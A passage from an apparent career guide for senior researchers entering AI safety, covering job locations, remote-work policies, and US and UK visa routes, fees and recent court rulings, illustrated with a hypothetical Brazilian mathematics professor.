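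Policy jobs cluster near governments. Coefficient Giving is headquartered in San Francisco, but its staff who work on the American government are in and around Washington. The European Commission's AI Office draws people to Brussels, and British ministers and regulators draw them to London. State politics can also affect where people work. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Policy Generalist* post involved California policy, so the employee had to spend about one week a month in the state.

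Organisations in the same city can share a building. Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) give researchers from different organisations a place to work and find mentors, and *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, a proposal written at LISA, notes that these places are often a newcomer's first contact with the field. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, tried offering shared workspace in its new London office in 2025. A researcher who works in such a building for a few months gets to know people who might later hire or recommend her.

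Employers may never advertise the jobs that would suit senior researchers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, employers often say they would love to hire people with many years or even decades of experience, but these roles may not appear on job boards. The vacancies on the *Jobs* page between 23 February and 6 March 2026 fit this account. None of the research vacancies had the label for ten or more years' experience, and UK AISI's opening for someone to lead a small team had the label for five to nine. Two weeks of vacancies is a small sample, and the same pattern would appear if employers didn't want older researchers. Either way, a professor may wait a long time for a suitable advertisement.

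### The argument over hubs

Andy Jones of Anthropic has argued for hubs from an employer's perspective. At an early stage, Anthropic expected staff to spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco. "It certainly loses us some talent," he wrote, but the company thought the benefits to its culture were worth it. He also doubted that anyone could deliberately move an established hub. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, considered leaving the Bay Area and had a better chance than most of succeeding, but the move never happened.

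Other defenders of hubs emphasise chance meetings. *Location Discussion Takeaways* cites Habryka, who started the current version of the forum LessWrong and thinks he probably wouldn't have done so without knowing a collaborator socially. He and the post's author had each worked at four organisations in the same community, which would have been much harder if each job change had meant moving house. These anecdotes come from people for whom the Bay Area worked out, and they leave out anyone who failed to meet a collaborator there or who met one online.

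How much a researcher loses by working remotely probably depends on the work. A commenter on *Do any AI alignment orgs hire remotely* argued that the loss is larger when a project isn't yet well defined, because people have to talk constantly to work out what they are doing. Running an agreed set of experiments from another city may be easy, but deciding which experiments to run is harder, and senior researchers spend much of their time on such decisions. Mathematics may be a partial exception, since mathematicians have long worked on vague problems with distant colleagues.

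The main argument for spreading the field across more cities is that some people can't move. *There should be more AI safety hubs* proposes shared offices in more places, with Seattle, Austin and Montreal among the candidates, because people in mid-career can't relocate as easily as recent graduates. A local office would let them meet others in the field and work for a distant employer without being alone at home. The post also argues that differences in researchers' priorities, already noticeable between Britain and California, produce better debate than gathering everyone in one city would. *Remote AI Alignment Overhang* suggests that capable people leave the field, or never enter it, because nearly all the advertised jobs require a move. Its author acknowledges that this is a hypothesis and discloses wanting a remote job.

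Two other arguments for dispersal apply less well to AI safety. Muro and Jacobs, in Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development*, object to the concentration of the whole AI industry in a few American cities, partly because they think it harms economic growth. Damian Tatum told members of the rationalist community, which overlaps with AI safety, to "go home", arguing that one more careful thinker does more good where there are few. That makes sense for his example of voting reform in Charleston, West Virginia, but less for testing a model in San Francisco. It might still apply to a Brazilian professor whose government has few people to ask about AI.

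Much of this disagreement depends on who would use a new office. If it attracts people who would never have moved to Berkeley, the field gains them at no loss to Berkeley. But people who would otherwise have moved give up some of the benefits Jones and Habryka describe, and the hub gets slightly worse for everybody still there. *There should be more AI safety hubs* concedes that this second effect could make new offices harmful overall. It also concedes that they are expensive, and that a city with no AI safety researchers has little use for an office, while researchers have little reason to gather there without one. None of these writers has data on which effect is larger. An office could collect some by asking its members whether they would have relocated if it hadn't opened.

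The case for spreading jobs across more places looks stronger for senior researchers than for students, because more of them have partners with jobs, children at school or a permanent post. But a researcher choosing now has to work with where the jobs already are. For most jobs at labs, she should expect to live near an office.

### Reading the location line

Job advertisements use a handful of phrases for location, and employers do not use them consistently.

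"On-site" normally means working at the office for most or all of the week. In June 2026, OpenAI's opening for a senior researcher in alignment training listed San Francisco as the only location. The full listing is still worth reading, because a job labeled on-site may allow other arrangements. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund marked its 2024 policy job as on-site in San Francisco, but the description allowed the employee to live in Washington and visit California each month.

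"Hybrid" means some time in the office, and the amount and pattern affect where an employee can live. Anthropic's early rule was a quarter of each month, or about five working days. An employee who can take those days together could live in another city and fly in, but one who has to come in every Tuesday needs to live nearby.

"Remote for exceptional candidates", or an office location that is merely "preferred", means that the employer will negotiate with someone it badly wants. Jones said that Anthropic's mild preference for full-time presence was "easily overwhelmed by a promising candidate". An established researcher has a better chance of getting such an exception than a recent graduate, and should ask about it before the interviews rather than after an offer. She should also check what the exception covers. For its *Policy Analyst (Berkeley, CA or Washington, DC)* post, CivAI prefers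 people in its Berkeley office and will consider people in Washington, but not someone working from Toronto. 80,000 Hours was more flexible about a recruiting post it advertised in August 2026. It preferred London, the Bay Area or Washington but would accept remote staff, at lower pay, if they shared a few working hours with Britain or the United States.

A remote job may still be limited to one country. Effective Altruism's job board listed a position managing alignment research at AE Studio, a technology company, as "Remote (US)". The employee can choose her city but will usually need the right to work in the US. Dovetail, another employer on the board, wanted a contractor to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The work might suit the São Paulo professor well, but the location was "Remote (United Kingdom)".

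Research jobs that can be done remotely from anywhere are the rarest kind. Epoch AI advertised such jobs for researchers and senior researchers in February 2026. "Remote" with no country named is ambiguous, so an applicant should ask where the employer can pay people. Timaeus, a research organisation, described its research positions as remote but named Berkeley, Melbourne and London, so a candidate elsewhere would need to find out whether those cities were requirements or examples.

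The professor should also ask about working hours. Jones found that most of the friction with remote colleagues came from time zone differences, and thought Anthropic might do better to specify a similar time zone than a place. By that standard, São Paulo is a reasonable location. It is four or five hours ahead of San Francisco, while London is usually eight, so she would share more of the working day with colleagues in California than a researcher in London would.

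## Getting permission to work in the United States

A foreigner who accepts a job in San Francisco or Berkeley usually needs approval from three sets of officials. The employer first files a petition with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides whether the job and the person fit a visa category. A US consulate then decides whether to issue the visa, and a border officer decides whether to admit her. Someone already in the country on another visa can often skip the consulate by asking USCIS for a change of status, which could save the employer the $100,000 H-1B fee introduced in September 2025.

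The O-1A, a temporary visa for people at the top of their field, is usually the first visa for a senior researcher to consider. It has no quota, and neither the 2025 fee nor its proposed replacement applies to it. The H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, is the next option, and is much easier to get through a university or research charity than through a company. The J-1, for exchange visitors, suits a sabbatical better than a new career. Permanent residence (a "green card") takes longest, but a researcher can start the process while holding an O-1A or H-1B, and two of the three suitable categories don't require an employer.

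| Route | Who files | Annual limit | Government filing fees | Paid fast processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-1A | Employer or agent | None | $530 (nonprofit) or $1,655 (large company) | 15 business days |
| H-1B, cap-exempt employer | Employer | None | From $960 | 15 business days |
| H-1B, quota | Employer, if selected | 85,000 | About $3,380, plus $215 to register | 15 business days |
| J-1 research scholar | Host institution | None | $220, paid by the visitor | None |
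| EB-1A green card | Researcher | By category and birthplace | $1,015 | 15 business days |
| EB-1B green card | Employer | By category and birthplace | $715 (nonprofit) or $1,315 (large company) | 15 business days |
| National-interest waiver | Researcher | By category and birthplace | $1,015 | 45 business days |

The lower H-1B figure comes from Sorokin's *State of California et al. v. Markwayne Mullin et al* (2026), a federal court order that put ordinary fees between $960 and $7,595. The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives a figure of about $3,380 for most employers. The O-1A, J-1 and green-card fees follow the schedule in force at the start of 2026. Legal fees are extra and can easily exceed the government fees.

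A decision can take months without fast processing. Fast processing costs up to $2,965, according to Hindustan Times' *US visa rule change*. USCIS promises only to respond within the stated time, and the response may be a request for more evidence. Immigration lawyers report that it increasingly misses that deadline. A proposal under federal review would lengthen the deadlines for fast processing.

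### O-1A

The law firm Colombo & Hurd explains that a US employer or agent has to sponsor an O-1A. A researcher with several part-time contracts can therefore use one agent for all of them. The first visa lasts up to three years and can be extended any number of times as long as the work continues.

An O-1A applicant without a Nobel Prize or a similar award has to meet at least three of eight criteria: recognised prizes, membership of associations that demand outstanding achievement, published material about her work, judging the work of others, original contributions of major significance, scholarly articles, a critical role at a distinguished organisation, and high pay. Almost any professor can document two of these, because she has written papers and reviewed other people's. For the third, the mathematics professor from São Paulo might show that other mathematicians have built on her theorems.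 An offer from a frontier lab could also help, because a high salary counts even if she has not started earning it.

Meeting three criteria isn't enough. USCIS's *O-1 Beneficiaries* (2025), part of the agency's manual for its officers, tells them to count the criteria first and then judge the whole record. The manual's chapter on the equivalent green card, USCIS's *Extraordinary Ability* (2025), describes the standard as being among the "small percentage who have risen to the very top of the field". It also warns that a very large file may contain too little persuasive evidence. A petition can fail because it shows a productive career but not that the person stands out from other productive people. Citation counts, named lectures and letters from strangers who have used the work might help show this, but letters of praise from friends won't.

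The petition also needs a written opinion from a peer group or an expert in the field. Pabian Law (2026) warned employers in November that USCIS now has more freedom to refuse some incomplete filings without asking for what is missing, so it helps to have all of this ready before filing.

Universities, by contrast, often advise trying other visas before the O-1. The University of Toledo recommends the O-1 only when the J-1 and H-1B aren't feasible. That order makes sense for a university that can file an H-1B petition at any time and with far less evidence than an O-1 requires, but much less so when the H-1B costs an extra $100,000.

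### How a record from another discipline counts

According to Stony Brook University's *O-1 Status*, an O-1A holder must be coming to the United States to "continue work" in their field. The EB-1A green card has a similar condition. This could be a serious problem for someone changing disciplines, depending heavily on how the petition describes the field.

The São Paulo professor has almost no record if her employer calls her field AI safety, whereas her whole career counts if it calls her field mathematics, but the job must then be recognisably mathematical. Theoretical work on agents would fit, since she would still be proving theorems. The same argument would be harder to make for a historian hired to manage a team that tests models, because his books are evidence of distinction in history and the job isn't history. A physicist who moved into machine learning five years ago falls between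 these two cases, and would do best to show that her recent papers, and not only her old ones, have attracted attention.

She needs letters from both mathematicians and AI safety researchers. Mathematicians can say where she ranks among mathematicians, and AI safety researchers can explain why the job uses the same expertise, but neither group would be very convincing on the other's point.

Hiring managers in AI safety prefer people they have already worked with, while USCIS officers have to rely on documents such as papers, prizes and press coverage. A professor may therefore find the visa easier to get than the job. A thirty-year-old research lead with a few impressive projects and no doctorate might interest several employers but could struggle to show USCIS that he is at the very top of any field.

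The H-1B depends much less on a researcher's standing in the field. By law, the job must require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific specialty, or its equivalent, and the worker must have one. A mismatch between degree and job is a common reason for refusal. A mathematics degree fits most technical research jobs, but a philosophy degree is a poor fit for a job in machine learning engineering.

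### H-1B through a university or research nonprofit

Sorokin's order lists the employers that the H-1B quota doesn't cover: universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, nonprofit research organisations and government research organisations. These cap-exempt employers can file a petition at any time of year without entering the annual selection.

To qualify for the H-1B cap exemption as a nonprofit research organisation, a safety nonprofit must be a tax-exempt charity and have research as a fundamental activity, under a definition in force since January 2025. METR and FAR.AI look likely to qualify. A group that mainly campaigns, makes grants or runs courses may not. A candidate should first ask whether USCIS has already approved a cap-exempt petition from that employer, because a refusal on this point would make her subject to the cap and could delay her by a year.

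An H-1B worker gets up to three years at first and normally six in total. The employer must pay at least the prevailing wage, which the Department of Labor sets for each occupation and area at four levels of experience. For universities and nonprofit research organisations, the department compares pay only with similar institutions, so a small charity in Berkeley needn't match OpenAI's salaries. The charity may still have to pay more soon, because a final rule raising all four levels had reached the last stage of federal review by 9 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances*. The version proposed in March would raise the top level from the 67th percentile of local pay for the occupation to the 88th. A job advertised as leading a research programme may fall into that level.

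If a researcher holds an H-1B through a cap-exempt nonprofit, a company lab that wants to hire her away must enter her in the H-1B selection, because her current visa didn't use a place in the quota. She can work part-time for the company without a quota place if she keeps her cap-exempt job and the company files its own petition.

Losing a job is also riskier on an H-1B, particularly at a nonprofit that depends on grants. According to Forum Together's *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program*, a worker who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes USCIS, sent the White House a proposal to abolish that grace period.

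### H-1B through the quota

Frontier labs and other companies compete for 65,000 H-1B places a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American institutions. A Brazilian doctorate doesn't qualify a researcher for the extra 20,000. Employers register candidates in March, file petitions from April for those selected, and can employ them from October. A researcher who receives an offer in May may wait seventeen months to start, even if she is selected the first time.

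Until recently USCIS chose H-1B candidates by an ordinary lottery. Under a rule that DHS published on 29 December 2025, a candidate now gets one to four entries, depending on which of the four prevailing wage levels her offered pay reaches. This helps people on high salaries. If each entry had a 20% chance of success (an invented figure), a candidate with four entries would have about a 59% chance of being selected, compared with 20% for a candidate with one, because she would miss out only if all four failed.

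At current benchmarks, a lab paying a base salary above $300,000 would probably get four entries. The pending wage rule would make that harder. Shares don't help, because the government looks at wages. Forum Together says the system may disadvantage smaller employers and recent graduates. It therefore favours senior researchers, provided that a company pays them a senior salary.

An executive order of 18 September 2026 tells agencies to consider whether an H-1B sponsor has laid off comparable American workers in the past year or plans to, according to Greenberg Traurig's *September 2026 H-1B Changes* (2026). A lab that closes one team while hiring from abroad for another should therefore expect more scrutiny.

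### J-1 and the two-year rule

A J-1 visa lets a researcher visit an American institution for up to five years. The host must be an approved exchange sponsor. Most research universities qualify, but small nonprofits generally don't. The host issues a certificate, and the researcher pays a registration fee and takes the certificate to a consulate. She doesn't need a USCIS petition or a prominent reputation. The post can't be on a tenure track. Consulates refuse applicants who don't seem to intend to go home, so applying for a green card first could hurt her chances.

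This would suit the São Paulo professor if she wanted a sabbatical in Berkeley. She could keep her permanent post and find out whether she likes the work.

However, a researcher who starts on a J-1 may be subject to the two-year home-residence rule, which requires her to spend two years in her home country before she can get an H-1B or a green card, unless the US government grants a waiver. The rule applies if a government paid for the exchange, if her skills are on the State Department's list of those her country needs, or if she came for medical training. It doesn't prevent her from getting an O-1A, but she must get the visa from a consulate abroad because she can't change status inside the United States.

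In December 2024 the State Department removed Brazil, China and India, among others, from the J-1 skills list. If a Brazilian mathematician is still subject to the two-year home-residence rule, the most likely reason is now her funding. If a Brazilian federal agency or the Fulbright programme pays for her year in Berkeley, she could be unable to accept an H-1B afterwards. She should read her J-1 certificate before accepting the grant, since it normally includes a preliminary finding on whether the rule applies.

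For now, J-1 holders can still stay as long as their programme lasts. In July 2026 DHS published a rule that would generally have limited their stays to four years before they had to apply for an extension, but Hindustan Times' *US court scraps Trump rule setting fixed stays for foreign students* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down on 16 November. Federal agencies are also investigating alleged misuse of exchange programmes at leading research institutions, according to Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026), and universities may become more cautious about whom they host.

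### Permanent residence

Most employers who sponsor a green card must first obtain labour certification, which requires them to advertise the job and show that no qualified American wants it. The government has become much stricter about this process. On 8 October 2026 it suspended eight large technology and consulting companies from the process, according to Legal 500. Three green card categories don't require labour certification, which makes them better options for a senior researcher.

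The EB-1A resembles the O-1A but is permanent, and the researcher can file for herself without a job offer. She must meet three of ten criteria, eight of which are close to the O-1A's and two of which mostly concern artists. Officers apply the same two-step review, often more strictly. Unlike the O-1A, the EB-1A counts only high pay that she has already earned, so a professor can't rely on the lab's offer letter. She must also show that she will continue in her field, which she can do with a detailed research plan or letters from prospective employers.

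The EB-1B is for outstanding professors and researchers. The employer files the petition, and the candidate needs three years of teaching or research, international recognition in an academic field and evidence for two of six criteria, including prizes, peer review, original contributions and scholarly articles. These requirements are easier to meet than the EB-1A's. An academic field means a subject that American universities teach, so her employer would again do better to rely on mathematics than on AI safety. The job must be permanent or tenure-track, and a fixed-term contract is a common reason for petitions to fail. An employer other than a university must also have at least three full-time researchers and a research record, so a new nonprofit with two staff can't use the EB-1B.

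The national-interest waiver belongs to a lower category, EB-2, for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability. The researcher can file for herself. She must show that her proposed work has substantial merit and national importance, that she is well placed to do it, and that the country would benefit from waiving the usual job offer and labour certification. This is often the best category for somebody changing disciplines because it focuses on what she plans to do. Saying that AI safety matters won't be enough, since officers often accept that a field is important but refuse the petition because the applicant hasn't shown why her own project is. She should therefore describe specific research and include letters from people who would use the results.

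Once her petition is approved, a researcher still has to apply for a green card, either at a consulate or from inside the United States for about $1,440 per family member. She may have to wait for an immigrant visa to become available. In the meantime, her partner's right to work depends on which temporary visa she holds.

### The $100,000 fee from 2025 to 2026

On 19 September 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation that barred new H-1B workers from entering unless their employers paid $100,000 (Federal Register, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, 2025). It took effect two days later, for a year. Its one exception is for people, companies or industries whose hiring DHS considers to be in the national interest.

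The proclamation's complaints are mainly about technology and outsourcing companies, but the payment also applies to universities and charities. The White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025) applied it to the next lottery and to "any other H-1B petitions", which included those from cap-exempt employers. McKenzie (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee*, confirms that these employers had no general exemption, so the universities that sued were defending an immediate interest.

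USCIS narrowed the fee in October 2025. Its guidance, which Sorokin quotes, applied the fee to new petitions for people outside the country without a valid H-1B visa, and for people inside the country whose employers asked for a visa to be collected abroad or who turned out not to qualify for a change of status. A Brazilian visiting Berkeley on a J-1 and not subject to the two-year rule could therefore switch to an H-1B without the fee, but an employer hiring the same person directly from São Paulo would have to pay it.

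Only 85 employers had paid the fee by 15 February 2026, according to a government court filing that Best Law Firms' *Court Blocks $100K H-1B Fee* cites. Forum Together reports that H-1B petitions going through consulates fell by 91% between September 2025 and May 2026, compared with the same months a year earlier. Some employers may have been waiting for the courts to rule, so the fall doesn't show how many would have paid if they had expected the fee to last.

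The courts disagreed about whether the fee was legal. In December 2025 a judge in Washington upheld it against a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities. The appeal court there heard arguments in March 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree. On 8 June, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for twenty states and set the policy aside. He found that the payment was a tax, which the president can't impose without Congress, and that the agencies had skipped the required public consultation. Financial Express' *Can Trump reinstate the $100,000 H-1B fee?* reports that he refused to confine the ruling to the states that sued, so it covered employers nationwide.

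Sorokin briefly paused his own ruling so that the appeal court could decide whether to suspend it for longer, and USCIS could collect the fee during that pause. University of Michigan International Center's *H-1B Fee Reinstated Pending Appeal* (2026) reported on 12 June that USCIS could demand the payment again. The pause ended on 24 July, when the appeal court refused to suspend the ruling for longer. National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026), published six weeks after the Michigan notice, reported that USCIS couldn't demand the payment. Both accounts were correct when published.

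The July order only kept the fee blocked while the appeal continued, though a later National Law Review article describes it as a decision on the appeal itself. Hindustan Times' *US court rejects Trump administration bid to revive $100,000 H-1B visa fee* quotes the judges' reasoning that the government would have to show that Congress had clearly given the president power to impose such a charge, and that it hadn't explained why that standard shouldn't apply.

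The government then tried two other approaches. On 25 August the Department of Homeland Security published *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), which proposes a $103,265 charge on every petition under the quota. This fee has gone through public consultation and relies on the department's power to recover its costs, so the objections that succeeded against the first fee may not work as well. It would exempt universities, nonprofit research organisations and government research bodies, but it would apply to people already in the United States, who were mostly exempt from the first fee. A lawyer quoted by McKenzie points out that the proposal contains no refund for an employer whose petition fails.

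On 18 September the president extended the original fee to 21 September 2027. A law firm argued in a note on Mondaq that USCIS might start charging it immediately, on the grounds that the earlier ruling applied only to the earlier proclamation. For about ten days, employers couldn't be sure whether they would be charged.

A second court addressed that theory on 30 September, when Judge Haywood Gilliam in California blocked the agencies from enforcing the payment under either proclamation. The Justice Action Center, which represents some of the plaintiffs, explains that he ruled on the agencies' procedure and left open whether the fee was an unlawful tax. The government could in principle satisfy him by holding a proper consultation, but that wouldn't address Sorokin's ruling. On 1 October, Ramesh (2026) reported in *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked* that the government wasn't collecting the fee.

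*California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty* (Davies and Mochernak, 2026) reports that this was still the position on 30 November 2026, and that the proposed replacement could take effect as early as March 2027. Appeals are pending in Boston and Washington, and conflicting rulings could take the original fee to the Supreme Court. Some of the school districts interviewed have stopped recruiting abroad even though they wouldn't have to pay the fee today, and a small nonprofit might do the same.

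### One researcher with two offers

Suppose the professor is in São Paulo with two offers, one from a cap-exempt nonprofit in Berkeley and one from a frontier lab in San Francisco. The table shows what each employer would have paid the government to file an H-1B petition at different times, excluding legal fees and the fee for faster processing. The lab's figures include $215 for registration.

| Date of filing | Nonprofit | Frontier lab |
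|---|---|---|
| Before 21 September 2025 | $960 | $3,595, if selected in March 2025 |
| 21 September 2025 to 8 June 2026 | $100,960 | $103,595, from April and only if selected |
| 8 June to about 12 June 2026 | $960 | $3,595, if selected in March 2026 |
| About 12 June to 24 July 2026 | $100,960 | $103,595, if selected and still in time to file |
| 24 July to 20 September 2026 | $960 | Too late for a new offer |
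| 21 to 30 September 2026 | $960, or $100,960 if USCIS enforced the extension | Too late for a new offer |
| 30 September to 30 November 2026 | $960 | Too late for a new offer |
| From April 2027, if the proposed fee takes effect | $960 | $106,860, if selected |

The nonprofit's filing cost varies by a factor of about a hundred, depending on the week it files. In March 2026, filing would have cost more than half of FAR.AI's top advertised salary. In November, it can file for less than the price of her flight, and she could start work early in 2027 if the consulate is quick.

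The court victories in July and September didn't help the lab with a new offer, because its deadline for registering her had passed in March and the quota was full. It must try again in March 2027, for a start in October, and the new fee may apply by then. The lab would owe that fee only when it filed, so it would pay nothing extra if she weren't selected.

If she joined the nonprofit first and moved to the lab later, the original fee wouldn't normally have applied, because she would already be in the country. The proposed fee probably would, because the lab would need a quota place for her. If the proposed fee took effect and a higher court revived the original one, a lab hiring directly from São Paulo might owe both. DHS says the proposed fee would come on top of "all other applicable fees or payments", which would bring the lab's total to $206,860.

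An O-1A would avoid nearly all of this. Under the fees in force at the start of 2026, the nonprofit would have paid $530 and the lab $1,655 on any date in the table, and neither would have faced a lottery. Her lawyers should therefore assess her for an O-1A before anyone worries about the H-1B fee. That fee matters most for good researchers whose records fall just short of the O-1A standard, and for employers who don't know about the O-1A.

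### Nationality and birthplace

So far the professor's Brazilian passport has hardly mattered. For some researchers, nationality settles the question before anybody reads their papers.

From 1 January 2026, a presidential proclamation barred or restricted the entry of nationals of 39 countries. Iranians could get almost no type of US visa. Nigerians couldn't get a J-1 or an immigrant visa (the visa new permanent residents collect abroad), but could still apply for an O-1A or H-1B. Around the same time, USCIS stopped deciding most applications from nationals of those countries who were already in the United States.

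On 21 January 2026 the State Department also paused immigrant visas for nationals of 75 countries, including Brazil. The pause didn't cover temporary visas, so the São Paulo professor could arrive on an O-1A and apply for her green card from inside the United States, but she couldn't count on getting one through the consulate in Brazil. In November, Pabian Law reported that new training for consular officers was still delaying green-card interviews around the world. The government can change these lists with little notice, so a candidate should check the State Department's current rules for every passport in the family before she resigns from her current job.

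Citizens of some countries have an easier time. Singaporeans and Chileans can use the H-1B1, which is similar to the H-1B but has its own quota. The US embassy in Singapore said in September 2025 that the $100,000 fee didn't apply to the H-1B1, according to another legal note on Mondaq. Australians can use the E-3. Canadians and Mexicans can use the TN, which covers a fixed list of professions that includes mathematicians and university teachers, and Canadians can apply for it at the border. If the professor were Canadian, she might not need most of the routes above until she wanted to stay permanently.

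Green-card queues depend on country of birth rather than citizenship. People born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7% of the green cards available each year, or roughly 2,800 in each of the EB-1 and EB-2 categories, including those for partners and children. Far more people born in India and China apply. A British professor who was born in Delhi and left as a baby waits in the Indian queue. If her partner was born in a country with a shorter queue, the couple can use that country instead.

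In January 2026 the State Department was reaching EB-1 applicants from India and China who had waited about three years. In EB-2, which includes the national-interest waiver, applicants from China had waited more than four years and those from India more than twelve. The cutoff dates move every month, sometimes backwards, and a long queue may grow faster than the government can clear it, so someone who joins now could wait longer.

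For a researcher born in India, qualifying for EB-1 instead of EB-2 could shorten the wait for a green card by a decade. But she can file for a national-interest waiver early and, once USCIS approves it, keep her place in the queue if she later qualifies for EB-1. If she is on an H-1B visa, the approved petition can also let her stay beyond the usual six years. She can live and work in California while she waits, but her right to stay depends on having an employer willing to sponsor her.

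## Getting permission to work in Britain, Canada and the European Union

Britain is the main alternative to the United States for a foreigner who wants to work among other AI safety researchers. London has UK AISI, Google DeepMind and several nonprofits, and a professor with a strong record can get a British visa without an employer's sponsorship or a lottery. But the visa costs a family far more up front than the American O-1A, and it doesn't make the professor eligible for every government post. Canada and the European Union also have good routes for scientists, but fewer AI safety employers.

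### Two British visas

The Global Talent visa is for leaders or potential leaders in a field. The Skilled Worker visa is for people with a job offer from an employer that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has approved as a sponsor. Global Talent is normally the better choice for a researcher who can get either, because it costs less and lets her change jobs freely.

A recognised body must first endorse a Global Talent applicant, unless she has won one of a short list of prizes. Jobbatical, a relocation company, lists the endorsing bodies for academics as the British Academy, the Royal Academy of Engineering, the Royal Society and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder. The mathematics professor from São Paulo would normally need the Royal Society's endorsement. Applicants with certain research posts or grants can use a fast track, and the others go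 through a fuller review by academics. The professor can apply as a mathematician, so her application doesn't depend on whether AI safety counts as an academic field.

Once a researcher has the visa, she can join a nonprofit, leave it for a lab or spend a year working on a grant without a new sponsor. This is useful in AI safety, where many employers depend on grants themselves.

The Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the government, reviewed the Global Talent visa in November 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Migration Advisory Committee Makes Recommendations On The Future Of The Global Talent* (2026), applications through the standard endorsement process rose from 2,700 in 2020 to 9,400 in 2025. The committee thought the visa was mostly working but worried about low earners. It estimated that 14% to 28% of the main applicants who got the visa in 2022/23 earned less than £22,300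 in their second year. It recommended requiring people who apply to stay permanently to earn at least a full-time minimum wage and show sustained work in their field. The government hasn't adopted these recommendations, but they could make it harder for a professor who lives on savings while she retrains to stay permanently.

An applicant for Britain's Skilled Worker visa needs a sponsor and a job in an eligible occupation that pays enough. *Skilled Worker visa*, the government's guide, put the minimum in August 2026 at £41,700 or the "going rate" for the occupation, whichever is higher. Someone with a relevant doctorate in science or mathematics can qualify on 70% to 90% of the going rate if the job pays at least £33,400. From spring 2027, the government plans to lower the going rates from the median for each occupation to the 25th percentile. Lee & Thompson's *UK Budget 2026* (2026) says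 the government will also raise the general minimum and abolish the discount for doctorates. Most senior posts pay enough under either set of rules, but some postdoctoral posts may not.

A small nonprofit that has never sponsored anyone can apply for a sponsor licence. It costs £611 for a small business or charity and the Home Office usually takes about eight weeks, which is a modest obstacle for an employer that has already spent months looking for a research lead.

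The greater drawback for the researcher is her dependence on her sponsor. If she wants to move from UK AISI to a lab, the lab must sponsor her, and if she loses her job, she generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor. The government wants to extend this to up to six months for the "highest-skilled" workers, starting in 2027. Withers' *UK Budget 2026* (2026) notes that the government hasn't defined this group and that the period will depend on how long a worker spent in the previous job.

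Nationality can also slow down a Skilled Worker application. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, citizens of many countries, including Brazil, need clearance from the Foreign Office before they take some research jobs in sensitive subjects such as AI and mathematics. As of 2025 the scheme didn't apply to the Global Talent visa, which is another reason to prefer that visa.

### What a family pays up front

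Most of the cost is the health surcharge, which gives migrants access to the National Health Service. Each family member must pay for all the years of the visa when they apply. *Apply for the Global Talent visa*, the official guide as of 21 August 2026, gives the usual rate as £1,035 a year, and the University of Oxford's *Endorsement and visa fees* gives £776 a year for children.

Suppose the São Paulo professor applies from Brazil for a five-year stay, with her partner and two children under 18. The Skilled Worker column takes the visa fees, which took effect on 8 April 2026, from NHS Employers' *Increases to visa fees announced* (2026) and the employer's skills charge from NHS Employers' *Skilled Worker Route*.

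| Charge | Global Talent | Skilled Worker | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement and visa fees, four people | £3,064 | £6,472 | Family, unless the employer agrees to |
| Health surcharge, two adults | £10,350 | £10,350 | Family, unless the employer agrees to |
| Health surcharge, two children | £7,760 | £7,760 | Family, unless the employer agrees to |
| Certificate of sponsorship | None | £525 | Employer |
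| Immigration Skills Charge | None | £6,600 | Employer |
| **Total** | **£21,174** | **£31,707** | |

The family pays £21,174 with a Global Talent visa and £24,582 with a Skilled Worker visa. The employer may pay less than the table shows, because small firms and charities pay a reduced skills charge and some scientific occupations are exempt. Sponsors are not allowed to recover the certificate fee, the skills charge or the cost of their licence from the worker, according to svoi-uk's anonymous guide for migrants, *How much does a Skilled Worker visa cost in 2026*.

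She could reduce the Global Talent bill to £13,930 by asking for three years instead of five. But the family would have to pay again if any of them needed more than three years to qualify for permanent residence, so this mostly helps people who are short of cash when they move.

Employers may reimburse visa fees and the surcharge, so a researcher should ask before accepting an offer. At the University of Oxford, the employing department pays the certificate and skills charge, while the applicant pays for the visas and surcharge and may get some of that money back (*Costs involved*). Oxford also lends staff money for visa costs, including Global Talent costs, and recovers it through the payroll. A researcher with a Global Talent visa can point out that her employer saves up to £7,125 in sponsorship charges, which could go towards her family's surcharge.

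Tax may reduce the value of an employer's help with immigration costs. Since 28 October 2026, an employer's payment of the certificate fee or skills charge no longer counts as a taxable benefit to the worker, under a change reported in Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’*. The announcement doesn't mention visa fees or the surcharge, so a researcher should ask whether she would owe tax on a reimbursement of either.

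*UK to reimburse Global Talent visa fees* (Singh, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the Treasury promised to refund visa fees for "select trailblazers" in advanced technology and for people joining promising British companies in priority sectors. In November the Migration Advisory Committee was still waiting for the scheme covering AI to begin. If the scheme refunds the visa fee but not the surcharge, the São Paulo family would get back at most £3,064 of its £21,174. The committee acknowledged that the surcharge was a real concern for families, but it didn't find enough evidence to recommend wider cuts.

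The £54 million Global Talent Fund pays universities and research institutions to recruit researchers over five years from 2025. Since August 2026, more than 100 companies have been able to use a fast track for the Global Talent visa, though The Straits Times' *Britain seeks to bring in more scientists by expanding research visa* names only AstraZeneca and Jaguar Land Rover. UKRI plans to add more companies from spring 2027, so an applicant joining an AI company would need to check whether it takes part.

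### How long permanent residence takes

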